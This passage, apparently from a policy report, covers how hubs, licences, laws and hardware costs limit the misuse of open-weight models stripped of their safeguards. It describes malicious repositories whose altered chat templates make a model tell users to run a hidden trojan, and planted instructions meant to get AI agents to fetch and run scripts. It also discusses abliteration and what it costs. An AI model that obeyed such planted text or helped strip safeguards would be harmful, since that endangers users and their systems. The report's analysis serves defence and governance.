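The same stripped model can also have legitimate users. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models help with catching criminals and with cybersecurity research, and NCITE's Samuel Hunter said that police may use one to simulate a terrorist attack. 何 reports that Alan Woodward, a security expert, sees obvious risks in releasing these models for free but accepts that they are effective tools for professionals investigating vulnerabilities. Any of these people might download the same file as a criminal, and the hub could not distinguish them by their downloads.

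Scanning for malware does not solve this problem, though it can work well for its own purpose. In November 2026 a security specialist named Düzgün reported on an examination of 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and identified five as malicious, with 2,428 downloads among them. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains how the most closely studied attack worked:

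1. The attackers appended a Windows program to the end of a model file, after the weights. Software that runs models does not read that part of the file, so the model worked normally.
2. They changed the chat template, the text that determines how a user's message is presented to the model, and added a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a certain command.
3. If the user ran this command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could then steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. A user who merely chatted with the model came to no harm.

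In three other repositories, hidden instructions tried to get AI agents to download and run a script by themselves.

Düzgün's free scanner looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions. An abliterated model need not contain either. Its weights are numbers in the usual format, so the scanner would correctly pass it as free of malware. A malware scan protects downloaders from malicious uploaders. It doesn't stop a downloader from using an abliterated model to harm other people, which is the worry about these models.

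To find models that don't refuse harmful requests, a hub would have to send each model such requests and count its refusals, as Sokhansanj did with 20 models. Doing this for three million models would be expensive, but a hub could start with the most downloaded. Interpreting the results would be harder. Unmodified models already comply with about a fifth of unsafe requests, so any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and the hub could not use a high compliance rate to tell a security researcher's tool from a criminal's.

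Undressing apps are easier to judge than hacking tools, because making a sexual image of a real person without consent breaks the policy no matter who asks or why. A hub that wanted to do more could start with these apps without first settling the argument about hacking tools.

### Where removed models go

The best-documented case is Civitai, a hub known mainly for image models. In May 2025 it announced a ban on models made to depict real people. 404 Media had already reported that people used Civitai to create nonconsensual pornography, but its *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors, the companies that let a site take money by card. That pressure is harder to ignore than bad publicity because a hub can't easily do without card payments.

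Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Its users had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier that month, when the company first indicated that its rules would change, and they sped up after the announcement. They downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found about 5,000 of them.

The ban therefore moved a large collection from one hub to another. It may still have reduced access, since someone browsing Civitai would no longer come across the models and would have to learn where they had gone. But the advance warning helped the archivists, and a rule at one hub is much less effective when a bigger hub accepts the same files. Hubs could share checksums so that each could block exact copies of what another had removed. Uploaders could defeat this by changing a single weight or by quantizing the model (storing each weight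 with fewer bits), since either changes the checksum.

People who spread malware through Hugging Face already plan for removal. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a campaign in which a new repository with the same malicious code and a different name appeared as soon as the first was removed. Late in 2026, the security company JFrog found 175 accounts with 3,501 malicious Spaces, all created on the same day. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the researchers think the attackers expect each batch of pages to last only a couple of days and have the next one ready by then.

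These campaigns show that Hugging Face can remove content in bulk when a violation is clear. Removal works better against malware than against stripped models, because deleting a malicious page keeps it from harming anyone new, at least until the next batch is uploaded, while downloaded copies of a stripped model remain usable.

Speed matters in both cases. In the spring of 2026, a malicious imitation of an OpenAI model topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attackers probably inflated the figure to make the page look trustworthy. Investigators linked the campaign to six more repositories, one of which posed as an uncensored version of a Gemma model. People who look for models stripped of safeguards among unknown uploaders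 run some risk of downloading a malicious one.

The evidence on whether removal reduces access is mostly indirect. When Hugging Face removed one version of GLM-5.3, anyone who wanted it could find another on the same account, perhaps after a minute's search. If Hugging Face removed every stripped version of GLM-5.3 and kept removing new ones, people would have to make their own or find a less familiar site. Sokhansanj considers the alternative sites far less widely used for language models, and notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, the main Chinese hub. Hugging Face therefore has more influence over casual users than the ease of copying would suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers removal from hosting sites a real barrier for these users.

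Outsiders cannot estimate how many people looked for a removed model and gave up, because Hugging Face publishes only monthly and all-time download totals, and for some repositories it publishes neither. Only the hub could estimate this from its own records.

### Hugging Face's case and the reply

Irene Solaiman, who directs public policy at Hugging Face, accepts that the company has to be permissive towards contributors even though a few of them make the site worse for others. A hub could let only verified members publish models, or check developers' profiles before giving them access to certain functions. In Clubic's account, such rules would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part, and Solaiman fears that open-source AI will become less open just when it has won so much public support. She also says that not every platform can afford the monitoring that Hugging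 Face is now expanding.

The company also cites its experience in July, when closed models blocked its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf later said the company needed a model it could adapt to security work, retrain quickly and run on its own machines, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Wolf acknowledged that the same features can help attackers. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former adviser on AI, went further in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), claiming that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security".

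This is a good argument for keeping capable, adaptable models available to defenders. It is a much weaker argument for an unfiltered undressing app, or for letting people without an account download a model that its maker advertises for ransomware. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, doubts that the benefits of stripped models outweigh their risks. The critics at Transformer complain more narrowly that a company of Hugging Face's size should not rely on journalists to find models that clearly violate its policy. Hugging Face could address this complaint without becoming less open to security researchers.

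Hubs have options between deleting a stripped model and offering it to everyone. 何 reports that the AI researcher Andrew Arditi wants people to be able to customise models without removing nearly all of their safeguards. A hub could also put stripped models behind a log-in and a manual review. A security company would have to fill in a form and wait, and the process would deter some casual users. Anyone who got through could upload the model again without these checks, so the hub would also have to look for copies.

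Weidmann, Heretic's author, told NPR that he was already working to keep his tool available to the public in case hubs take down abliterated models. He objects to the idea that only the powerful should have unrestricted AI, and a removal would presumably make him more determined.

The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Qazinform, and has promised that developers will still be able to upload and download models. Nvidia can afford far more moderation than Hugging Face could alone. It also has a commercial reason to keep open models plentiful, since people buy its chips to run them.

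Some users still expect restrictions. Bloggers have urged people to save the models they care about while they can, and one recommended keeping even models too large for their current computer. When Hugging Face removed the modified GLM-5.3 in October, the security publication Hive Security stressed that there was no evidence of a connection with Nvidia, Qazinform reports. When one blogger predicted a shutdown, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied that "we're not going anywhere". But everyone who followed the bloggers' advice now has copies that a later policy change would not remove.

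## Can a licence or a law restrain someone who has the weights?

A developer can use a licence to try to govern the copies that other people already have. A use-restricting licence lets anyone run, change and share the model as long as they follow an acceptable-use policy, which bans uses such as writing malware or making sexual images of children. Anyone who publishes a derivative has to pass the policy on to its users, who have to pass it on in turn.

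The policy is ordinary text, on a web page or in a file next to the weights. Fine-tuning or quantizing a model produces a new file, and the terms reach that file's users only if the person who made it copies them across. If a model goes through four people before it reaches an attacker, the policy works only if all four copy the terms and the attacker chooses to follow them.

### How many models come with limits

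BigScience, a research collaboration, wrote a licence restricting the use of its language model BLOOM, and a more general one, OpenRAIL-M. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with a licence from the same family. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable-use policy, while Google published a separate policy for Gemma and referred to it on the models' pages. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences don't limit use. They mainly require people who redistribute the work to keep the licence text and copyright notices.

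Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted the terms of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| Terms | Limits on use | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT and other permissive licences | None in the licence | 61.4% |
| Custom licences, such as Llama's and OpenRAIL | Policy is part of the licence | 17.8% |
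| Gemma's terms | Separate policy, mentioned on the model's page | 3.4% |

Most of the remaining models state no licence at all.

Some developers want both a permissive licence and a usage policy. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500, under Apache 2.0. It also has a usage policy on its website, but neither the models' pages nor their licences mention it, so a user could read both and not know the policy exists. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy could bind anyone, because Apache grants broad rights without conditions on use and lists everything it requires of people who redistribute the work. Other licences approved by the Open Source Initiative cannot ban military use either, because the Initiative rejects any licence that discriminates against a field of activity.

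Many popular models have licences that don't restrict how they are used, so even someone who takes licences seriously can usually avoid such restrictions lawfully. A surveillance company whose lawyer rejects Llama's licence can use an Apache-licensed model instead. Releasing a safer successor model has the same limitation, because people can choose a different model.

### What happens to the terms downstream

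*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to compare the licences declared by fine-tuned models with those declared by their parents. The licences drifted from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards copyleft, which lets people modify a work if they share the result on the same terms. For example, models with a Llama 3 licence tend to be ancestors of models labelled Apache 2.0. Some of these changes depart from the parent's terms. The researchers suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply.

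Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly the restrictions disappear. They extracted just over a million links between models and their derivatives from an October 2025 snapshot of 2.14 million repositories, then used a program to search the licence texts for restrictions on use. In a test on 200 licences, the program found 91% of those with restrictions, and 96% of the licences it flagged had them. The researchers then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with restrictions, for up to ten steps.

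The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. After $h$ steps, it was roughly

$$r(h) = 2^{-h/1.31},$$

or about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied to a derivative. An outsider could do so for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 9% at the seventh, which they call the "governance horizon" because the share drops below a threshold of 20% there. The name makes the terms sound more durable than they are, since an outsider already can't identify them for most direct derivatives.

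Openness alone probably doesn't explain the loss. When the researchers followed restrictive licences through Python packages, restrictiveness fell by more than half over two steps and then roughly levelled off. Software packages usually list their dependencies in machine-readable form, but a derivative model works just as well if nobody records its parent. The comparison is loose because the researchers measured how strict the copyleft terms were for software and whether use restrictions were present for models.

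A hub could repair some of this. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that fills in a missing licence from the model's ancestors, and the horizon did not move until the hub applied the rule to more than half of the affected models. Many families have no stated licence anywhere for a descendant to inherit. A rule that gives every model a definite licence, defaulting to a restrictive one when there is nothing to inherit, worked better. When the hub enforced it for three quarters of the affected models, the horizon moved to about 20 steps on average, though individual runs ranged from 8 to more than 30. Either rule would help a company that wants to know its obligations, but would do little about an uploader who lies about where a model came from.

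Restrictions survive even less often when a model is built into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned any of 9,112 well-liked models. They parsed the code to confirm that it loaded the model, then ran a licence scanner on each project. The application's licence conflicted with the model's in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%). In most of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to applications that also had an AI-specific licence.

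The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the rules Jewitt and colleagues wrote for AI licences, an application must carry the model's original terms. The rate was 3.2% under rules based on the European Commission's licensing tool, which does not cover such terms, and 1.1% under an earlier research team's rules. The stricter rules are closer to what AI licences require, but mismatched labels don't necessarily mean that anyone has misused the model. For example, a programmer can put his own code under the MIT licence while the code downloads Llama from Meta's page, which still displays Meta's terms. The audit is therefore better evidence that people overlook the terms than that they use models in ways the terms forbid.

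Carelessness may explain many of these conflicts. The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of them, so most of these developers could have complied by choosing another label. People also neglect licences that require very little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In the 28,724 chains where every link had a permissive label, 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text that the label is supposed to stand for. Even when a model had both the text and a proper copyright notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. If people don't copy a short text file, they are unlikely to pass on a policy that limits what their own users may do.

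### Could a developer enforce the terms in court?

A licence normally works because the owner permits something the law otherwise forbids. Someone who breaks the conditions loses that permission, and copying the work then infringes copyright. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that this mechanism probably fails for weights under US law.

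Henderson and Lemley start from the US Copyright Office's view that copyright protects only what a human author has created. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers in the weights. The weights are also functional, and copyright does not cover methods of operation. Courts do protect compiled software, which is also a file of numbers that nobody can read, but Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because it is a translation of code that a person wrote, and no person wrote the weights in any form. Developers also can't easily claim the weights as a compilation of training data, since they mostly collected that data from other people's websites.

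Without copyright, the developer must rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Anna accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama and uploads it elsewhere without the terms, and Ben downloads her copy. Meta may have a claim against Anna, but Ben never agreed to its terms. Even people who download a model from the developer's own page may not have agreed to anything. Chae and colleagues note that US courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, so the developer has a better case if people must click "accept" before downloading.

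A claim against Anna could also fail. Federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims to stop companies from creating private versions of copyright, and courts disagree about how far this goes. Henderson and Lemley think narrow rules against harmful use have a better chance than rules against competing with the developer. It is also unclear what damages Meta could claim. The law against breaking digital locks is unlikely to help, because anyone may download the weights, which have no lock. When Henderson and Lemley published their article, they knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over such terms.

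Other scholars share at least the premise. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay published by the Texas Law Review, describes model weights as neither expressive works nor discrete inventions, and similar doubts exist about Canadian and EU law. However, no court has settled the question, and some researchers write as if copyright applies. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues warn that a model without its licence text may fall back under ordinary copyright, so that only its author may use it. If Henderson and Lemley are right, there may be no copyright in the model at all. The warning seems safest for the code and documentation that come with a model, because people usually wrote them.

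Chae and colleagues argue that a licence can also be useful without a lawsuit. They accept that violations are hard to detect and to pursue across borders, but they expect clear terms to shape what users regard as acceptable and to give hubs a reason to remove violators. They also propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models, with a use policy attached and a grant that covers rights besides copyright. This would remove the conflict between Apache and a separate policy and might strengthen the developer's case against Anna, but it would not create a contract with Ben.

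In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from People's Liberation Army institutes, had used one of Meta's early Llama models to build a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's policy prohibited military uses and espionage. The company said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke this policy, but that a single outdated model was irrelevant given China's own spending on AI. A few days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors. The policy had not stopped the Chinese researchers, though it had given American contractors a reason to wait for an exception.

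### Companies and anonymous users

A legal restriction adds about $pL$ to $c(m)$, which stood for the effort of using a model in the earlier comparison of old and new models. Here $p$ is the chance that somebody identifies the user and takes action, and $L$ is the loss he would then suffer.

For a company, both the chance of a dispute and its cost can be large enough to matter. It has a name, an address and assets, and its customers or investors may ask what its product is built on. A 2% chance of a dispute that costs $5 million has an expected cost of $100,000, which may be more than the cost of switching to another model. Even a weak claim can deter a company. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to avoid slow and expensive litigation even if they would probably win. They have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they cite research that people feel bound by contracts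 that a court would not uphold. However, nobody seems to have counted how many harmful products such terms have prevented, and the audits suggest that a great many small developers never think about them.

For someone who uploads models stripped of their safeguards under a pseudonym, or runs one at home, the probability $p$ of being penalised is close to zero. A tougher licence raises only the penalty $L$, so the expected penalty $pL$ stays close to zero.

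The terms can therefore restrain the wrong people. Llama 3.2's policy forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", so abliterating the model breaks the terms even if nobody uses it to do harm. The policy makes no exception for good-faith research, so a university team that wants to measure how easily the safeguards come off has to worry about a clause that an anonymous uploader can ignore.

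### Laws that apply without a licence

Legislators can prohibit conduct directly, and a statute binds even people who never agreed to a model's licence. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach, partly because laws go through a political process, while a company writes its terms alone. They concede that in the United States a company's terms can prohibit more than a law can, because the First Amendment limits laws against hate speech and disinformation. It is much less of an obstacle to laws against child abuse imagery or sexual images made without consent.

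California has tried to combine law and licence. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers of open-weight models to watermark the models' output as AI-made, and to license the models on the condition that users preserve the watermarking. If nobody can enforce the licence, this part of the law works only when people who modify the model choose to comply.

The UK government went further with its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. As proposed, the bill would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the suspect had used the tool to make an image. The offence depends on the tool's purpose, so it would cover a derivative fine-tuned on abuse images, but presumably not an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion that could be misused in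 the same way.

An offence like this does not let the police see what is on a private computer. They would mostly find the tool after seizing a suspect's devices for another reason, or by tracing someone who sells or shares it. That makes $p$ higher for suppliers than for people who keep the tool to themselves. Suppliers may also be the more important target, because each can equip many people. A clear prohibition also gives hubs and payment companies a reason to act without arguing about a developer's licence.

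The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026. It is part of a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force in July, The National Law Review reported, and that also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Act does not impose a professional user's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The ban should therefore mainly affect companies that offer undressing tools to the public, while national criminal law will largely have to deal with a teenager who runs such a model at home. Duties to take down the images and the Commission's power to order a recall are separate tools.

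Authorities can already use older laws against the companies. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of undressing websites under California's unfair competition law. The complaint described how people had modified openly available image models to make fake nude pictures, but the case did not depend on any model's licence terms. The operators ran businesses with websites that investigators could visit.

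*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models legally responsible for foreseeable harm, along the lines of the EU's revised product liability rules, which already treat software as a product. This would give companies that sell or host a model a financial reason to test it and add filters. It would also leave hobbyists alone, which is good for research but means the most careless uploaders would face no new liability. The paper compares weights to encryption software rather than to centrifuges, because anyone can copy them instantly, and concludes that governments should concentrate on hardware.

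In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempting published weights. According to the LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox*, the bureau's reason was that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". Legal protection for computer code as speech was another obstacle to controls.

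The exemption also covered models that people had developed from published weights, provided that the additional training took no more than $10^{25}$ operations or 10% of the original training, whichever was higher. Hardly any derivative would exceed this. By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights each, came to

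$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, about a millionth of the limit.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A future rule without the exemption could stop an American company from publishing its next model, because the company is identifiable and has a lot to lose. It could not retrieve weights that people abroad had already downloaded, and it would not apply to a Chinese developer publishing its own model.

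## How much hardware does it take to misuse a large open model?

Even someone the courts can't find needs a machine that can run the model. The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer, and this obstacle doesn't depend on enforcement. Its size depends mainly on how much memory the weights take up and how fast the machine can read them.

### Memory and speed

A model with $N$ weights, each stored with $b$ bits, takes up

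$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

bytes, since a byte is eight bits. A trillion weights need 2 TB at 16 bits, a common precision for training, and 500 GB at 4 bits. A top gaming graphics card has 32 GB.

Quantizing a model to 4 bits means rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. Small groups of weights share a scaling factor, which takes some extra space, and developers usually keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. The files are therefore a little larger than 4 bits per weight would imply. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, so it should need 550 GB at 4 bits and 2.2 TB at 16. The actual files are 626 GB and 2.22 TB, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*.

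The machine also needs working memory, mostly to keep track of the conversation so far. Kimi K2.6, a model published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights. Its 4-bit file is 594 GB, and Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* puts the memory needed to run it at about 640 GB.

To produce one token, the machine has to read every weight that takes part in the calculation. With a single user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If $A$ weights take part and the memory delivers $B$ bytes a second, the number of tokens per second is at most

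$$r_{\max} = \frac{B}{A \times b/8}.$$

A model that used all of its trillion weights at 4 bits would read 500 GB for each token, so memory that delivers 500 GB a second would allow only one token a second. The largest open models avoid this with a mixture-of-experts design, in which most layers contain many small networks ("experts") and a router picks a few of them for each token. Ergo has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight of them plus one that is always on, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. If a model uses only 50 billion of its trillion weights for each token, it reads 25 GB per token, and the same memory allows up to 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

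A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts for each token, which makes it faster to run. But the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory, and an attacker needs as much memory as for a dense model of the same total size.

The formula gives an upper limit on speed, and large machines run well below it because their chips also have to exchange results. Moonshot's bigger model, Kimi K3, reads roughly 52 GB per token. Nvidia's GB300 chips each read about 8 TB a second, so the theoretical limit for 16 of them is about 2,500 tokens a second. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, reports 118 tokens a second on 16 such chips. The speed rose to 370 when a small model guessed several tokens ahead and Kimi K3 checked the guesses together.

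### What the strongest open models need

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used for each token. Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, so anyone with the weights can use the compact file without loss of quality. The file is still 1.56 TB, which takes about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in early November 2026, is the same size, according to the AI-written blog post *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026).

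Estimates of the hardware needed to run Kimi K3 vary a lot because they are meant for different buyers. The hosting company Spheron quotes Moonshot's own advice to use 64 or more chips, and the set-ups in Nvidia's *Kimi K3* use between 16 and 48. Both are for companies that serve many customers at once. vLLM found that the model "can barely fit" on a single server with eight B300 chips. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran it on 32 older H100s, which are not on the official list of supported hardware. The model was ready for questions eleven minutes after the software started, and the machines cost $64 an hour.

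This works out at $2 an hour per chip, which gives a rough cost of renting machines for the other leading models. DeepSeek lists its V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion weights, with 49 billion used per token. Mistral's Large 4, released in late October, has 1 trillion weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Z.AI's page for *GLM-5.3* lists 753 billion weights. In the table, only the Kimi K3 rent comes from an actual run. The other rents assume the same price per chip and enough eight-chip servers, with 640 GB each, to hold the weights and some working memory.

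| Model | Weights | Size at about 4 bits | H100 chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 32 | $64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | about 850 GB | 16 | $32 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 626 GB | 16 | $32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 530–600 GB | 8 or 16 | $16–32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | about 400 GB | 8 | $16 |

Buying a new server with eight of the latest chips typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, and renting Hyperstack's 32 chips for a year would cost about $560,000. Few individuals could pay that much. But an attacker who needs the model for a weekend could rent the same chips for 48 hours for about $3,100.

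### Making do with a cheaper machine

Weight holders can shrink a model further by quantizing it below 4 bits per weight. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* offers versions as small as 594 GB, or about 1.7 bits per weight on average. Unsloth checked how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token was the same as the original's. The two matched 79% of the time for the 594 GB version and 90% for an 861 GB version. A different token can be a harmless synonym or a wrong number, and a mistake early in a long task can spoil the rest. Unsloth, which has an interest in saying so, calls the smallest version "surprisingly usable", but the match rate doesn't show how well the model would do at a cyberattack or at advising on a laboratory procedure.

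Compressing a model this far takes skill. Unsloth compared its smallest version with someone else's slightly larger one, which was 21 times worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. However, attackers don't need this skill, since they can download Unsloth's version.

Offloading is another way to save money. The software keeps the parts of the model that every token needs on the graphics card and puts the experts in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* describes running a model with a trillion weights, compressed to 240 GB, at around ten tokens a second on one 24 GB graphics card with about 256 GB of ordinary memory. This speed fits the formula. The model uses about 32 billion weights per token, or nearly 8 GB after compression, so generating ten tokens a second requires reading about 80 GB a second, roughly what a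 good desktop's memory can deliver.

If ordinary memory is also too small, the software reads weights from the disk as it needs them. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* says that this slows a model that might otherwise generate five to ten tokens a second to less than one. One person has reported running Kimi K3 on a laptop with 96 GB of memory at about three tokens a minute. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and at that speed 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than four and a half days.

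Between these extremes, one hobbyist estimated that a second-hand server with 3 TB of ordinary memory would cost about $10,000. It could hold Kimi K3 uncompressed. If the memory delivered 200 GB a second, the model could produce at most four tokens a second, which a patient person could tolerate for occasional questions.

### Chatting, running agents and changing the model

An attacker's hardware costs depend on what he wants to do with the model. Asking it questions costs the least. Generating a million tokens, about the length of seven or eight novels, with a stripped version of Kimi K3 would take 14 hours and cost about $900 on Hyperstack's machines, at 20 tokens a second. A slow machine at home could do it in a few months with no rental cost. Hardware is therefore a weak barrier to biological attacks, because someone planning one would mostly need advice, and the slow part of his work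 would be in the laboratory.

Agents need far more output because they work through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and trying again when something fails. Z.AI tested *GLM-5.3* on 869 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. It solved 105 with two hours per task and 130 with six. Z.AI calculated these time limits for a speed of 115 tokens a second. A home computer producing ten tokens a second would need up to 69 hours to match six hours at that speed, and almost seven years to attempt all 869 tasks one after another.

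A rented server handles this much better because it can use each weight it reads for several conversations at once, which lowers the cost per agent. Unsloth gives about 20 tokens a second per conversation for Kimi K3 on B200 chips, and more than 120 in total. The savings are smaller than for a model without experts, since different conversations often use different experts.

Amazon's own tests suggest what professional hosting costs. Kimi K3.1 Pro took an average of 21.7 minutes and $1.58 to complete a software engineering task, Mint reports, and Ergo took 14.3 minutes and $1.41. At those prices, a thousand attempts would cost around $1,500. Hacking tasks may take longer, and an attacker who wants to avoid a hosting company's filters would have to run the model on machines he controls. Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips for a week would cost him about $10,750, however many agents he ran.

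Abliteration should cost little more than chatting with the model. Finding the pattern to disable only requires running the model on a set of requests, so it takes roughly as much memory as chatting and no long training. If the work on Kimi K3 took ten hours, which is a guess, renting the chips would cost $640. The person doing it would also need to know how to handle a model spread over 32 chips, which is harder than using Heretic on a small one.

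Fine-tuning methods differ in how much hardware they need. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones. It needs somewhat more memory than running the model. Tse and colleagues expect skilled developers to be able to do both LoRA and model editing on a single server.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Besides the weight itself, the standard method stores the direction in which to change it, a more precise copy and two running averages, which together take about 16 bytes. For Kimi K3 this comes to

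$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 16 \approx 45\ \text{TB},$$

which would fill 560 H100s. Surprisingly, the calculation itself would not take long. By the estimate of six operations per weight for each token, counting only the weights that take part, training on 300 million tokens (as much as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models) needs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The 560 chips could finish in under an hour, even at a tenth of their rated speed. At $2 per chip, an hour costs $1,120.

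The actual bill would be many times higher, since the first attempts would probably fail and the team would have to pay for the chips while it fixed the software. But for a group with some money, finding 560 connected chips and people who can train a model on them is probably harder than paying for the computing. This is a real obstacle for attackers trying to restore knowledge that a developer has filtered out of a very large model, unless they can get by with LoRA.

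The model versions people publish are consistent with these differences in cost. In early September 2026, Hugging Face listed 37 quantized versions of *GLM-5.3* and only three fine-tuned ones. But the model was still new, and most users may have had no reason to retrain it.

### How soon the same abilities fit on a gaming card

Kimi K3 will stay expensive to run until hardware gets cheaper. But an attacker could wait for a smaller model with the same abilities.

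Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. The research institute compared the best scores of any model with the best scores of open models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card. It estimated that the small models lagged by 6 to 12 months, according to a copy of its analysis kept by Longterm Wiki. The card was an Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 and could run models with up to 40 billion weights. A model of that size takes about 20 GB at 4 bits per weight. Epoch used four measures: two sets of exam questions, an index that combines several tests, and a ranking based on users' votes.

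The lag is measured from the best models of any kind, open or closed, so it includes the time open developers need to catch up with closed ones. The delay due to hardware alone must be even shorter.

Epoch warned that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. The estimate also dates from 2025, and none of its four measures focuses on long agent tasks, where small models may take longer to catch up. DeepSeek says that V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, reasons roughly as well as V4 Pro when given more time, but does slightly worse at recalling facts and at the most complex agent tasks. Storing many rare facts takes a lot of weights, so a small model that writes good code may still contain much less information about an obscure pathogen than a large one, although its user can partly compensate by giving it documents.

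Much of the catching up comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. They collect the large model's answers to many questions, then train the small model on those answers or on the probabilities the large model assigned to each possible next token. Collecting similar worked examples from people would have been very expensive. The small model can learn the large model's way of solving a problem without the capacity to store all of the large model's knowledge.

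Tunguz, an investor, claims that Google's Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o and runs on a phone. By his count, the number of weights needed to match GPT-4o's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by a factor of 450 in 23 months, which he attributes partly to distillation. HumanEval consists of short exercises, so the same score doesn't mean the same general ability. The reduction is smaller in an example from larger models. The hosting company Vultr describes GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights, as better than GLM-5.2, which has the same 753-billion-weight base as GLM-5.3. Users could therefore get better performance with less than half the memory.

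*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If this continues, work that costs $64 in hardware rental today would cost roughly $6 to $13 in a year and about $1 to $3 in two years. The decline comes from cheaper chips, better models and competition between hosts. An attacker who kept using Kimi K3 would save less, because they wouldn't benefit from better models.

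### Whom the cost stops

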